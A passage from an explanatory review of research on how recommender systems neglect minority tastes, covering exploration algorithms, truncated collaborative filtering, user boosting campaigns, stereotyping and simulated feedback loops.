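| 0.99 | 100 | about −0.1% | about +53% |
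| 0.999 | 1,000 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

In the last row, the platform could raise average utility by more than half by testing niche items, and would lose about one click in 9,000. A manager who saw both columns would presumably accept that loss. But an algorithm that maximises engagement uses only the first column, so it won't test if the number there is even slightly negative.

PEAR can raise utility without measuring it because the model is set up so that anyone who likes the niche item likes it very much. PEAR detects only who picks the item. If those users liked it only mildly, PEAR would behave in much the same way but raise utility much less.

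PEAR could also miss mild preferences. Suppose a minority user values the niche item at 2 and the popular one at 1. They would pick the niche item on about two visits in three, so a platform that stopped offering it after one refusal would wrongly class about a third of such users as majority users on the first visit. It would then show them only popular items and have no chance to correct the mistake.

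### DICE: exploration without knowing the values

A real platform doesn't know how its users' tastes are distributed, so Besbes and colleagues propose DICE, short for "diverse-then-customized". It shows every user a mix of popular and niche items for a fixed number of visits, then uses each user's choices to decide which kind to recommend.

DICE needs less knowledge than PEAR but explores for longer, since it has no rule for stopping early. In the two-group model above, with $\delta=0.99$, a DICE window of ten visits would reduce total engagement by about 1%, compared with about 0.1% for PEAR.

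Besbes and colleagues tested DICE in simulations that drew each user's value for niche items from a generalised Pareto distribution instead of dividing users into two groups. Most values in this distribution are low and a few are very high. A parameter $\xi$ sets how extreme the high values are, and the simulations used 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.99 and 0.999. DICE delivered substantially more utility than always showing popular items, with little loss of engagement.

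These simulations show that the result doesn't depend on having exactly two types of user. They are less useful for checking the assumption of extreme enthusiasm, because the distribution has no upper limit. Its variance is infinite when $\xi$ is 0.5 or more, and as $\xi$ approaches 1, a few very large values make up more and more of the total.

### If enthusiasm has a limit

In PEAR's model, the value of a niche item to the users who want it grows without limit as their share of all users shrinks. Each of them values it at 999 if they are one user in a thousand, and at 999,999 if they are one in a million. This assumption keeps the minority's contribution to the average near 1 at any size, and it accounts for the whole gain of 53.7%.

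It seems more natural to assume a limit on how much anyone can enjoy a film or a song. Suppose the limit is 9, the value the formula gives for a minority of 10%. The table compares the long-run gains in average utility, once the utility lost to learning is negligible.

| Minority's share | Value of a niche item, no cap | Gain in average utility, no cap | Gain with value capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
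| 10% | 9 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 52.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 53.6% | 0.4% |

With the cap, the gain from testing shrinks in proportion to the minority's size. If the minority is small enough, testing lowers average utility, because the majority's small loss during the test outweighs the minority's total gain. With 100 visits per user, this happens when the minority's share is below about 0.07%.

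The cap also limits how much average utility an engagement-maximising platform can forgo by not testing niche items. With 100 visits per user on average, such a platform tests them when the minority is larger than about 0.6%. At that size, the capped gain from testing is only about 2% of average utility, and it is less for smaller minorities. With ten visits, the platform tests niche items only when the minority is larger than about 6%, and the forgone gain can reach 20%. So if enthusiasm has a limit, the loss in average welfare is serious mainly on services that each user visits only a few times.

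A minority user who never sees the niche item gets 1.86 per visit instead of 9, whether the minority is one user in ten or one in ten thousand. The size of the group changes only how much this loss affects the average across all users.

The comparison also shows why exploration can be worthwhile for groups far too small to outvote the majority on a single slate shown to everyone. Each majority user loses about 0.5 in total, nearly all of it on the first visit, while each minority user gains about 7 on every visit. Over 100 visits, one minority user's gain offsets the losses of about 1,400 majority users.

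### The second slot

Exploration reduces engagement only slightly in this model because a popular item always stays on the screen. With only one slot, testing a niche item means showing a majority user nothing they like. Their engagement would fall from 0.731 to 0.269, a drop of 63% rather than the 10.6% when a popular item stays. Average utility on the first visit wouldn't rise, even without a cap on enthusiasm, because the minority's gain would exactly cancel the majority's loss. A platform with 100 visits per user would need a minority of about 2.3%, rather than 0.6%, before testing raised engagement. A feed that plays one video at a time is closer to the one-slot case than a page of thumbnails is.

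Companion items are useful more generally. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2026), in *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions*, consider a shop that lists a new product whose quality is unknown until someone buys and reviews it. The shop could display the product alone, which would bring the first sale sooner, or beside its best sellers, which would earn more in the meantime. Baek and colleagues prove that displaying it with the best sellers is better whenever all products bring in the same revenue and the new one has some chance of being displayed permanently.

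The reason is a property of the logit model, in which each option's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. Suppose that leaving without buying has a weight of 1, the new product a weight of 0.5, and the best sellers a combined weight of 4.5. If the new product is shown alone, it takes three customers on average to sell one, and two of them buy nothing. If it is shown with the best sellers, it takes twelve customers on average, but still only two buy nothing and the other ten buy something, so including the best sellers lengthens the test without adding lost sales.

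With several new products, the best number to display at once depends on how likely they are to beat the existing ones. In one example with four slots, the best slate has two new products and the two strongest known ones. Among standard algorithms, UCB can display far too many new products, while Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate from the current probability distribution and acts as if it were true, can display far too few.

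This extends the point about the second slot but not the point about minorities. In the model used by Baek and colleagues, a product has the same underlying appeal to every customer, and they all learn it from one review. A niche product that most people dislike would be a weak product in this model, and the shop would drop it. PEAR has to run its test again for each new user, because one user's reaction gives no information about the next user's.

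### Evidence from live platforms

Showing everyone the same hits would not maximise engagement at Netflix, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would on real platforms. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix replaced its current system with random choice, and by 12% if it recommended by popularity alone. A list of hits therefore achieves only about a quarter of the current system's gain over random choice. The paper's model attributes the largest gains from targeting to mid-sized titles, which have a sizeable but specific audience. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a platform whose users return often has good reason to learn about any group that isn't tiny. The theorem's model predicts neglect for the smallest audiences, and very niche titles do gain less from targeting at Netflix.

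Other trials support the claim that a platform can show less familiar items without losing much engagement. *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack* (2025) describes a correction for how often a video platform has already shown each item. In live tests, the correction reduced over-recommended content by 40% and increased the number of different items retrieved by 25%, while engagement held steady.

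But how the platform chooses what to test matters a great deal. On the short-video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, only 6.2% of what users see comes from categories they haven't recently encountered. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that boosting such content brought no measurable benefit and risked reducing engagement. The paper's method instead drew on videos that the ranking system had scored highly but never shown. About 86% of the videos it supplied came from unfamiliar categories, and users watched them properly slightly more often than the platform's average video. PEAR's test is blunter, since it offers every new user a niche item that almost all of them will dislike.

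Users will also tolerate only so much exploration. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) used film data from MovieLens and music data from Last.fm to find the point at which more exploration stops improving a user's recommendations. Users with short histories reached it first. A platform also has the most to learn about these users, so a fixed-length window, like the one in DICE, may suit them worst.

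None of these results measures how much minority users gain. Meta's survey comes closest because it replaces some guesswork about interests with direct answers. Only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests were real. A model trained on survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. When Meta added the model to its ranking system and tested it on more than 10 million users, people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

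Here, better information about what users value raised both satisfaction and engagement, so the old system wasn't at the engagement maximum that the theorem describes. Meta lists users with sparse histories among those it still needs to serve better, and it reports averages over all users, which could rise even if the smallest groups saw no improvement.

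## Collaborative filtering that discards minority tastes

In Besbes and colleagues' model, the platform never tests niche items, so it has no evidence of who likes them. A collaborative filter can lose a minority's taste even after users have revealed it, because it compresses their ratings and discards the weakest patterns first. Fedorova and colleagues prove under what conditions this harms a minority, and ask whether other users can prevent it by deliberately engaging with content they don't want.

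### Ratings as a sum of patterns

A ratings matrix is a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each entry shows how much that user likes the item or interacts with it. Most entries are unknown because each user tries only a tiny part of the catalogue, so the recommender has to predict them.

To do this, it assumes that a few basic profiles account for most people's tastes. The rank of a table is the smallest number of profiles needed to build every row by scaling and adding them. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with a rank of two.

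| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| User 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| User 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first two rows serve as the profiles. User 3 has the same tastes as user 2, and user 4's row is five times user 1's. Suppose a system has the first two rows and two of user 4's ratings, 5 for item 1 and 0 for item 2. If it assumes the matrix has rank two, the only row that fits user 4 is five times the first, so it predicts a rating of 20 for item 4.

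Real tastes are messier, so the system looks for a low-rank table that comes close to the data. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes a table $R$ as a sum of patterns:

$$R=\sum_j \sigma_j\,\mathbf{u}_j\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}.$$

Each pattern pairs a list of users, $\mathbf{u}_j$, with a list of items, $\mathbf{v}_j$, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ is its strength. Truncation keeps the $k$ strongest patterns and deletes the rest. The resulting table has the smallest total squared error of any table of rank $k$.

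Suppose eight users rate item 1 at 1, two other users rate item 2 at 1, and all other ratings are 0. This table has one pattern for each group. Because each group likes a single item that nobody else likes, a pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its group's squared ratings, which is $\sqrt 8\approx 2.83$ for the majority and $\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$ for the minority. Deleting the majority's pattern would cause a squared error of 8, while deleting the minority's would cause an error of only 2. Truncating to one pattern therefore drops the minority's taste, for much the same reason that a group-blind recommender shows everyone the majority's item.

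### Tastes below the exploration limit

In the model used by Fedorova and colleagues, the platform keeps every pattern stronger than a limit $\alpha$ and deletes the others. They call $\alpha$ the exploration limit because it represents how much the platform can learn.

The limit stands in for a more complicated process, in which the platform sees ratings only for items it has shown and fills in the rest of the table using the lowest rank that fits them. In one example from Fedorova and colleagues, ten users choose among ten items, and two of the users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If the platform doesn't show those two users their items, it misses only 2 of 100 ratings. The lowest-rank table with the most zeros then gives both items a rating of zero for everyone, and the two users get poor recommendations. Other tables can fit the same data equally well, so this outcome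 isn't inevitable. Finding the lowest-rank table is computationally intractable in general, so they analyse truncation instead.

The theorem assumes that the majority and the minority like entirely different items, and that the weakest majority pattern is stronger than the strongest minority pattern. If the exploration limit lies between those two strengths, every majority user gets a favourite item, while every minority user gets a popular item they value at zero.

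In the example with ten users, a limit of 1.5 keeps the majority's pattern, at 2.83, and deletes the minority's, at 1.41. The two minority users' rows now contain only zeros, so the system has no basis for ranking items for them. It falls back on the most popular item, so everyone gets item 1. Total utility is 8 out of a possible 10.

A pattern's strength depends on the ratings as well as on how many users share it. If the two minority users had rated item 2 at 1.1 instead of 1, their pattern would have a strength of 1.56 and would not be discarded.

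The system ignores item 2, even though both minority users have said they like it, because the model makes recommendations only from the truncated table. A real platform could look up a user's history and show more of the same. The theorem more realistically describes how a system predicts reactions to content a user hasn't tried, since those predictions have to come from patterns in other people's behaviour.

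### How many patterns a niche artist needs

Compression treats popular and niche items unevenly in music data. In *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023) applied the same truncation, which they call principal component analysis (PCA), to the listening records of 1,867 Last.fm users and 1,529 artists. They gradually increased the number of patterns kept and measured how accurately the compressed table reproduced the listening data for each artist.

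Halving the error took an average of 78 patterns for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For the singer Claudia Leitte, it took more than 1,000 patterns to bring the error below 20%. A model with 20 to 100 dimensions, the range that De Pasquale and colleagues describe as typical, would therefore lose most of what this method could record about the least popular artists.

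Popular artists had a different problem, because some of the strongest patterns each described a single star and almost nothing else. Such a pattern reproduces the list of people who already listen to that star but can't predict who else would enjoy the music, so it uses up some of the model's capacity without improving anyone's recommendations.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Item-Weighted PCA, which gives less popular items more weight when it chooses patterns. They tested it by hiding a fifth of each dataset and checking how many of the hidden items appeared in users' top 20 recommendations. With 32 patterns, it found 51.7% more hidden items than ordinary PCA on Last.fm and 16% more on film data from MovieLens. A stronger correction, which scales every item to the same popularity before compressing, did worse than Item-Weighted PCA.

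Here, protecting niche items made recommendations more accurate on average, so some of the loss from truncation is avoidable. A platform with a more advanced recommender may gain less, because Item-Weighted PCA performed about as well as several newer methods. The accuracy figures are averages over all users. Liu and colleagues don't measure listeners with niche tastes separately, but infer from the errors for niche artists that these listeners are worse off.

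### Users who boost a minority's content

A platform has to choose to apply a correction like this one. Fedorova and colleagues study how users can act without its help, by engaging with a minority's favourite content until the system starts to take account of it. They cite TikTok campaigns in which users tried to promote posts by Black creators, and books by authors from marginalised groups, because they believed the algorithm was suppressing this content.

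They also surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. This shows that the idea is familiar to ordinary users, but the sample is small and the figure includes attempts that weren't meant to help a minority.

In the ten-user example, suppose four of the eight majority users also rate item 2 at 0.8, although they don't want it. The strength of the second pattern rises from 1.41 to about 1.63, above the limit of 1.5, so the system keeps both patterns and reproduces the table exactly. The two minority users now get item 2. The majority users still get item 1, including the four who rated item 2, because they rate item 1 higher, at 1. All ten users now get their favourite, and total utility rises from 8 to 10.

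More boosters don't always help, as the next table shows for boosts of 0.8.

| Majority users who boost item 2 | Strength of the second pattern | Does the system keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | No |
| 1 | 1.59 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.63 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.54 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.41 | No |
| 7 | 1.26 | No |
| 8 | 1.07 | No |

One booster is enough here, but six are too many. When most fans of item 1 also rate item 2, one pattern, "likes both", describes nearly all the data, and the two users who like only item 2 become a small exception. With eight boosters, the system keeps only the shared pattern. It then predicts that the minority users would rate item 1 at 0.50 and item 2 at 0.47, so it shows them item 1.

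A large campaign could even erase a taste that the system would otherwise keep. With a limit of 1.3, the system keeps the minority's pattern, at 1.41, without any help. If all eight majority users then boost item 2 at 0.8, the second pattern drops to 1.07 and the system deletes it.

The size of the boost matters too. Four boosters have to rate item 2 above about 0.45 to lift its pattern over the limit of 1.5. But if they rate it at 1.2, higher than their real favourite, the system treats it as their favourite and recommends it to them as well as to the minority users. Total utility then falls to 6, lower than with no boosting.

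### When a boost is guaranteed to work

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a boost works if it satisfies two conditions. The boost, $\eta$, has to be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, and the exploration limit has to satisfy

$$\alpha<\sqrt{\min\{\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2,\ \eta^2c+s\}-\eta\sqrt{n}\,A}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{maj}}$ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, $c$ is the number of boosters, and $s$ is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans. $n$ is the number of popular items, and $A$ is the highest total rating the boosters give to any one of them.

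The term $\eta^2c+s$ measures how much attention the boosted item gets. The next term, $\eta\sqrt n\,A$, is a penalty for boosters who share tastes, since their boosts are easy to mistake for part of an existing pattern.

With four boosters at 0.8, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{4.56-3.2}\approx1.17$, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover the successful boost in the example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be quite strict.

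Recruiting boosters with different favourites appears to help more than recruiting boosters who share one. Suppose there are four popular items instead of one, each with eight different fans who rate it 1. If one fan of each item boosts the minority's item by rating it 0.8, the guaranteed bound rises to 1.72, and the actual strength of the weakest pattern is 1.98. Four boosters with the same favourite reached only 1.63.

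Fedorova and colleagues provide an algorithm that calculates a suitable boost from seven quantities, including the platform's exploration limit and the strength of the weakest majority pattern, both of which users are unlikely to know. A further theorem shows that estimates suffice if they are close enough to the true values, but checking this also requires information about the whole ratings matrix.

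The guarantee covers only "picky" users, who like the boosted item and nothing else. Minority users with other tastes gain nothing from the boost and still get recommendations for popular items or the boosted one.

### Why a platform might welcome the protest

According to Fedorova and colleagues, the platform may benefit from these campaigns, even though the users who take part often see them as resistance to it. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, it gains whenever a boost succeeds, because more users get what they like. If it wants engagement, which the paper defines as the sum of the interactions that users report, every boost adds to the total. In the ten-user example, four boosts of 0.8 raise engagement from 10 to 13.2.

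But engagement rises even when the boost fails. Eight boosters would raise it to 16.4, but the minority would still get item 1. Four boosts of 1.2 would raise it to 14.8, but total utility would fall from 8 to 6. A platform that tracked only engagement would count all these campaigns as successes and rate the useful one lowest.

The calculation also assumes that interactions with boosted content add to users' other activity. If people have a fixed amount of time to spend on the platform, these interactions would replace others, and the gain in engagement could disappear.

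### A test with a book recommender

To test boosting in a more realistic setting, Fedorova and colleagues built a recommender from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model from Alibaba. They trained it on the histories of 85,238 Goodreads users who read young-adult fiction. The model received up to 25 of a user's most recent interactions from before 2015, along with the titles of four books from 2015. It had to pick the two that the user had added to their shelf from among two random ones.

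On 21,310 other users, the model got both books right 66.9% of the time and at least one right 98.8% of the time. Random guessing would get both right about 17% of the time and at least one right about 83% of the time, so the 98.8% is less impressive than it looks. The model relied heavily on popularity. When readers of less popular books had popular titles among their options, it almost always recommended those.

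For the simulated campaign, Fedorova and colleagues selected ten little-known books by ten different authors as targets. The collective was a random 80% of the training users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the targets. For each member, the researchers replaced the less popular of the two books that the model was supposed to pick with a target book. They also gave each member one, three or seven invented interactions with earlier books by the target authors, each with a rating of 4 out of 5. This produced three new training sets, each used to train a new model.

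The table shows how the models performed. Its second column adds up the paper's results for the ten authors, covering readers who had shelved a target book and whose other options included two books by widely read authors.

| Earlier books added per member | Target book recommended to a reader who had shelved it | Both books right, all test users | One book right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
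| No campaign | 47 of 149 (32%) | 66.9% | 31.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 145 of 149 (97%) | 64.8% | 33.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 145 of 149 (97%) | 65.1% | 33.6% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 142 of 149 (95%) | 64.0% | 34.6% | 1.4% |

The campaign worked very well for the target books, and one extra interaction per member was as effective as seven. Fedorova and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal because the share of users with at least one correct book fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But the share with both books correct fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points, or roughly 380 to 620 test users. That loss isn't negligible next to the about 98 additional readers who were offered a target book they wanted, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different sets of options.

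Another limitation of the test is that the target book was a correct answer in all 149 cases, so a model that recommended target books to everyone would have scored 100%. The general accuracy test would rarely reveal this problem, since its wrong options were random books from 2015 and few of them would have been targets. The experiment shows that a campaign can make a recommender promote niche books, but not that the recommender learns which users want them.

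The size of the collective is another limitation. Few real campaigns could enlist 80% of the readers of bestsellers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too, given how large the effect was, but didn't train more models because of the cost.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who promote an underrepresented artist by strategically placing a song in playlists they control. They tested this on a recommender model released by a major music streaming company and found that carefully designed strategies can be effective without necessarily being adversarial.

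### The same lever in the hands of bots

A recommender that responds to sincere boosters will respond to fake ones too. Fedorova and colleagues leave bots to future work, but their model suggests what could happen. In the ten-user example without boosting, suppose nine bots each give a new item, item 3, a rating of 1. Their pattern has a strength of 3, so the system keeps it, and item 3 becomes the most popular, with a total rating of 9 against 8 for item 1.

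The system still recommends item 1 to the eight majority users, because it has kept the pattern of their tastes. It has deleted the minority users' pattern, so it shows them the most popular item, which is now item 3. In this model, the users whose real tastes the system has discarded are the most exposed to manipulation.

A platform could defend itself by ignoring coordinated activity that doesn't match users' usual behaviour. That would also block helpful campaigns, since their participants' ratings are just as insincere as those from bots.

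### If tastes overlap

The main theorem requires that majority and minority users like none of the same items. In reality, someone who loves an obscure genre usually enjoys some hits as well. If the two minority users in the example also rated item 1 at 0.5, the strength of the second pattern would fall from 1.41 to 1.36. The system would discard their favourite item slightly more easily, but they would lose only half as much utility when it showed them item 1 instead.

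Fedorova and colleagues prove a similar result for overlapping tastes, and show that boosting can still help. But the proof requires a very large gap in popularity. With a catalogue of 100 items, their assumptions imply that each popular item has a total rating more than 5,600 times that of the best-liked niche item. The small example shows that the effect can occur with a much smaller gap, but the theorem doesn't establish how common the effect is.

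Overlapping tastes can also lead the system to recognise a user's niche taste but neglect their other tastes. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) shows that two items may never appear together in anyone's recommendations, even if each can appear on its own.

The analysis concerns the usual design, in which each user and each item has a list of numbers, or vector, and an item's score for a user is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose there are four items with the vectors (2, 4), (−2, 2), (−3, −1) and (3, −3). Each item ranks first for some possible user vector, but no user vector makes items 1 and 3 the top two.

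A user who likes both equally might have the vector (−1, 1), which gives each of them a score of 2. It also gives item 2, which lies between them, a score of 4. Changing the user's vector can't solve this. Adding the vectors of items 1 and 3 gives (−1, 3), which is a weighted average of the totals for three other pairs:

$$(-1,3)=0.4\,(0,6)+0.4\,(-5,1)+0.2\,(5,1).$$

These are the totals for items 1 and 2, items 2 and 3, and items 1 and 4. The combined score of items 1 and 3 is therefore always an average of these totals, so at least one of the other pairs scores at least as high, whatever the user's history.

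Items end up far apart in this way when the people who like one tend to dislike the other. The system then treats a pattern in the population as a fact about every individual. Guo and colleagues call this stereotyping and point out that it could particularly affect cultural minorities, whose members may like both their own culture's content and content that everyone likes.

This was tested in a simulation with 20,000 users, 500 items and five topics. One topic appealed only to a minority of 20% of users, each of whom also liked one of the other topics. Recommendations based on true tastes would have drawn about 45% of minority users' items from the minority topic and combined topics in 30% of their two-item slates. The trained system drew more than 99% of their items from the minority topic and never showed them a mixed slate.

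Here minority users get almost nothing but niche items, whereas in the truncation model they get only popular ones. Someone who checked only whether minority users were receiving minority content would miss this failure.

Real ratings point the same way, though less conclusively. Guo and colleagues trained a standard model on about 9 million MovieLens ratings and looked at its top two recommendations for each of 69,878 users from the 400 most popular films. The model recommended 89% of the films to at least one user, but its recommendations included only 8.1% of the possible pairs. Nobody knows these users' true tastes, so some of the missing pairs may be films that no one would want together. In a simulation with the same number of users and known tastes, recommendations based on those tastes covered 53.5% of pairs, while the trained model's covered 35.7%.

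Larger vectors solve the problem with truncation, where keeping one more pattern would have been enough to save the minority's taste. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, however, they made little difference to which pairs users received, even with 128 numbers per vector. The larger models could usually represent a user who liked an unusual pair, but standard training didn't produce such user vectors.

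Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors, one for each interest, and scoring each item with the vector that gives it the highest score. In the four-item example, if a user had the vectors (1, 2) and (−2, −1), item 1 would score 10 with the first and item 3 would score 7 with the second. Item 2 would score only 2, so items 1 and 3 would now appear together.

Guo and colleagues prove that if each user has at least as many vectors as there are recommendation slots, any combination of items can be recommended, provided that each item can be recommended on its own. Suitable vectors therefore exist, but a system might not learn them from limited data. Guo and colleagues didn't train such a model, but they cite Cen and colleagues (2020), who did and found that it captured users' multiple interests better. The system would still have to learn a separate vector for a user's rare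 taste from the few other people who share it.

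## Simulated feedback loops on real ratings, and how far to trust them

Fedorova and colleagues study what a recommender loses when it compresses ratings that users have already given. On a working platform, the ratings keep changing because recommendations influence what people click on and buy. Outside researchers can rarely follow this feedback loop on a live service for years, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which a program simulates users' choices and a real recommendation algorithm retrains on them.

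In several simulations, the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike, and in one it changed women's profiles more than men's. But the designer of a simulation decides how its simulated users choose, and some of the findings depend heavily on that rule.

### An invented community with known tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users and gave each a true utility between 0 and 1 for every item. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item they hadn't had before. Users knew 98% of an item's utility on average, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. They multiplied the utility they knew about by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's position, and picked the item with the highest result. For a user to pick the tenth item over the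 first, its known utility therefore had to be about 6.3 times as high.

Four recommenders ranked items by popularity, by content, by the tastes of a user's friends, or by matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering. Two more served as baselines, one ranking items at random and the other by each user's true utility, which no real platform could do.

To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common would score 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the score the same pair would have had under the ideal ranking.

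When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round, all of them except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users paired at random also became more alike, most of all under the popularity ranking.

The users who lost the most utility generally overlapped most with their neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the model captures these users' tastes poorly, but they define no minority group, so the simulation can't confirm this. The loss is measured against a platform that knows everyone's tastes perfectly. Despite the paper's title, they claim in the abstract only that behaviour becomes more homogeneous "without increasing utility". In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to account for the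 recommender's influence both raised utility and reduced homogeneity.

### Men and women on MovieLens

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from real ratings in the MovieLens 1M dataset and compared men with women. The dataset contains 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. Women made up 28% of the users but supplied only 25% of the ratings, because they rated fewer films on average.

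The simulation ran separately for three algorithms, with 20 rounds each. UserKNN predicts a user's ratings from those of the 50 most similar users. BPR is a matrix factorisation method that learns to rank films a user has rated above films they haven't. MostPopular recommends to each user the most popular films they haven't seen.

1. Set aside 20% of the ratings and train the algorithm on the rest.
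2. Produce a ranked list of films for every user.
3. Choose a film from the user's list, with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\cdot\text{rank}}$, where $\alpha$ is negative, so that higher-ranked films are likelier choices.
4. Invent a rating for the film from the user's average rating, the film's average rating and some random noise.
5. Add the film to the user's profile, unless it is already there, and start the next round with the enlarged data.

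The third step, the acceptance rule, depends on $\alpha$, but the paper doesn't give its value. If $\alpha$ is −0.1, the first film on the list is 2.5 times as likely to be the user's choice as the tenth, while at −1 it is about 8,100 times as likely. Whatever the value, simulated users never turn down a film because they dislike it. A man and a woman with the same list choose from it in the same way, so their tastes matter only through what the algorithm puts on the list.

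The fourth step also raises a question. Its formula is

$$\omega=\bar s_u+\mathrm{sd}(s_u)\,\bar s_i+\eta,$$

where $\bar s_u$ and $\mathrm{sd}(s_u)$ are the average and standard deviation of the user's ratings, $\bar s_i$ is the film's average rating and $\eta$ is noise. The program rounds the result to a whole number from 1 to 5. Taken literally, this gives nearly every film a 5. A user with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1 would give a film that averages 3.5 a score of 7 before noise. The formula makes more sense if $\bar s_i$ means how far the film is above or below a typical film, but the paper doesn't say so. Any distortion would mainly affect UserKNN, which uses the ratings themselves.

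Mansoury and colleagues described each profile by its mix of genres, counting a film with two genres as half of each. They then measured how far one mix $P$ was from another, $Q$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_g P_g\ln\frac{P_g}{Q_g},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. If a profile starts at 60% drama and 40% action and moves to 50% of each, the divergence from its starting point is about 0.02. If it moves on to 40% drama and 60% action, the divergence is about 0.08, so a shift twice as large counts roughly four times as much.

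Under all three algorithms, the average popularity of recommended items rose and users' profiles moved away from their starting points. Women's profiles moved significantly further than men's. The genre mixes of men and women also converged. Women's overall mix moved towards the whole population's starting mix, while men's moved slightly away from it.

Because men supplied 75% of the ratings, the population's average starting mix was about three times as close to the men's mix as to the women's, so women's profiles had further to move to reach it. Mansoury and colleagues add that the recommended films were more likely to be ones that men had rated, because men had rated more films. The algorithms favoured the most popular films, and men had done most to make them popular, which may explain why men's profiles didn't also move towards the average.

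Some of the difference may come from the number of films each group had rated rather than from taste. The men had rated 174 films each on average and the women 144. If every user added 20 films, the new ones would make up about 10% of a typical man's profile and 12% of a typical woman's, so the same recommendations would change the woman's profile more. The convergence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation has no run with random recommendations. Random films would also pull men's and women's profiles together, towards the genre mix of the catalogue.

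The simulation changed the record of women's preferences, not what women like. The simulated women have no tastes beyond the ratings that real women once gave. Mansoury and colleagues make this distinction and warn that a recommender that learns from the altered profiles may no longer capture users' true preferences. The simulation shows how a system's picture of a smaller group's tastes could become less accurate if its members accepted whatever ranked highly, but it doesn't measure how much they would enjoy the films.

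### Shopping, music and restaurants

Users in the newer simulations can also choose items without the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. For each purchase, a customer picks from the recommender's list of 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. An adoption rate of zero gives a baseline without recommendations. The researchers retrained each of the seven recommenders every month on the latest four months of data.

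Compared with no adoption, full adoption spread each customer's purchases more evenly over the categories they bought. The Gini coefficient, an index of unevenness, fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the algorithm. Across all customers, purchases usually became more concentrated. Whether customers became more alike depended on the algorithm. The average overlap between two customers rose by 110% under LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items, but fell by 33% under NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate of the seven algorithms.

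The paper splits users only by how much they buy. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the increase in individual variety, while the lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the models had too little data on light buyers to recommend effectively to them. Light buyers supply a small share of the data, but they don't necessarily share a taste.

A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tested eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. On Amazon, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between customers for three of the recommenders. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most about 15%, and fell slightly for one recommender. Listening there is spread over 9,254 artists, so two listeners have less in common to begin with. The data include users'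 age and gender, but the paper doesn't report results for any group of users.

In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used phone location records from October 2016 to March 2017 to simulate about three years of food trips under a recommendation feedback loop. They simulated 4,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit areas and 8,000 in the Chicago area. Residents kept their real timetables, but on each food trip they went to one of up to 20 recommended venues within reach. A venue dropped off the list for the week once it had received 1.5 times its real number of visits.

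The recommender retrained every week, while a control version trained only once. With retraining, 21% to 71% of venues had no simulated visitors by the end, depending on the area and the algorithm, compared with 5% to 30% in the control. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss in every case. A venue that had received no visits for four months disappeared from the training data, so the system could no longer recommend it. The loss was greatest in neighbourhoods that already had little activity, and somewhat greater in poorer neighbourhoods than in richer ones.

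Weng and colleagues also measured how evenly each resident's time was divided among people from the four income quartiles:

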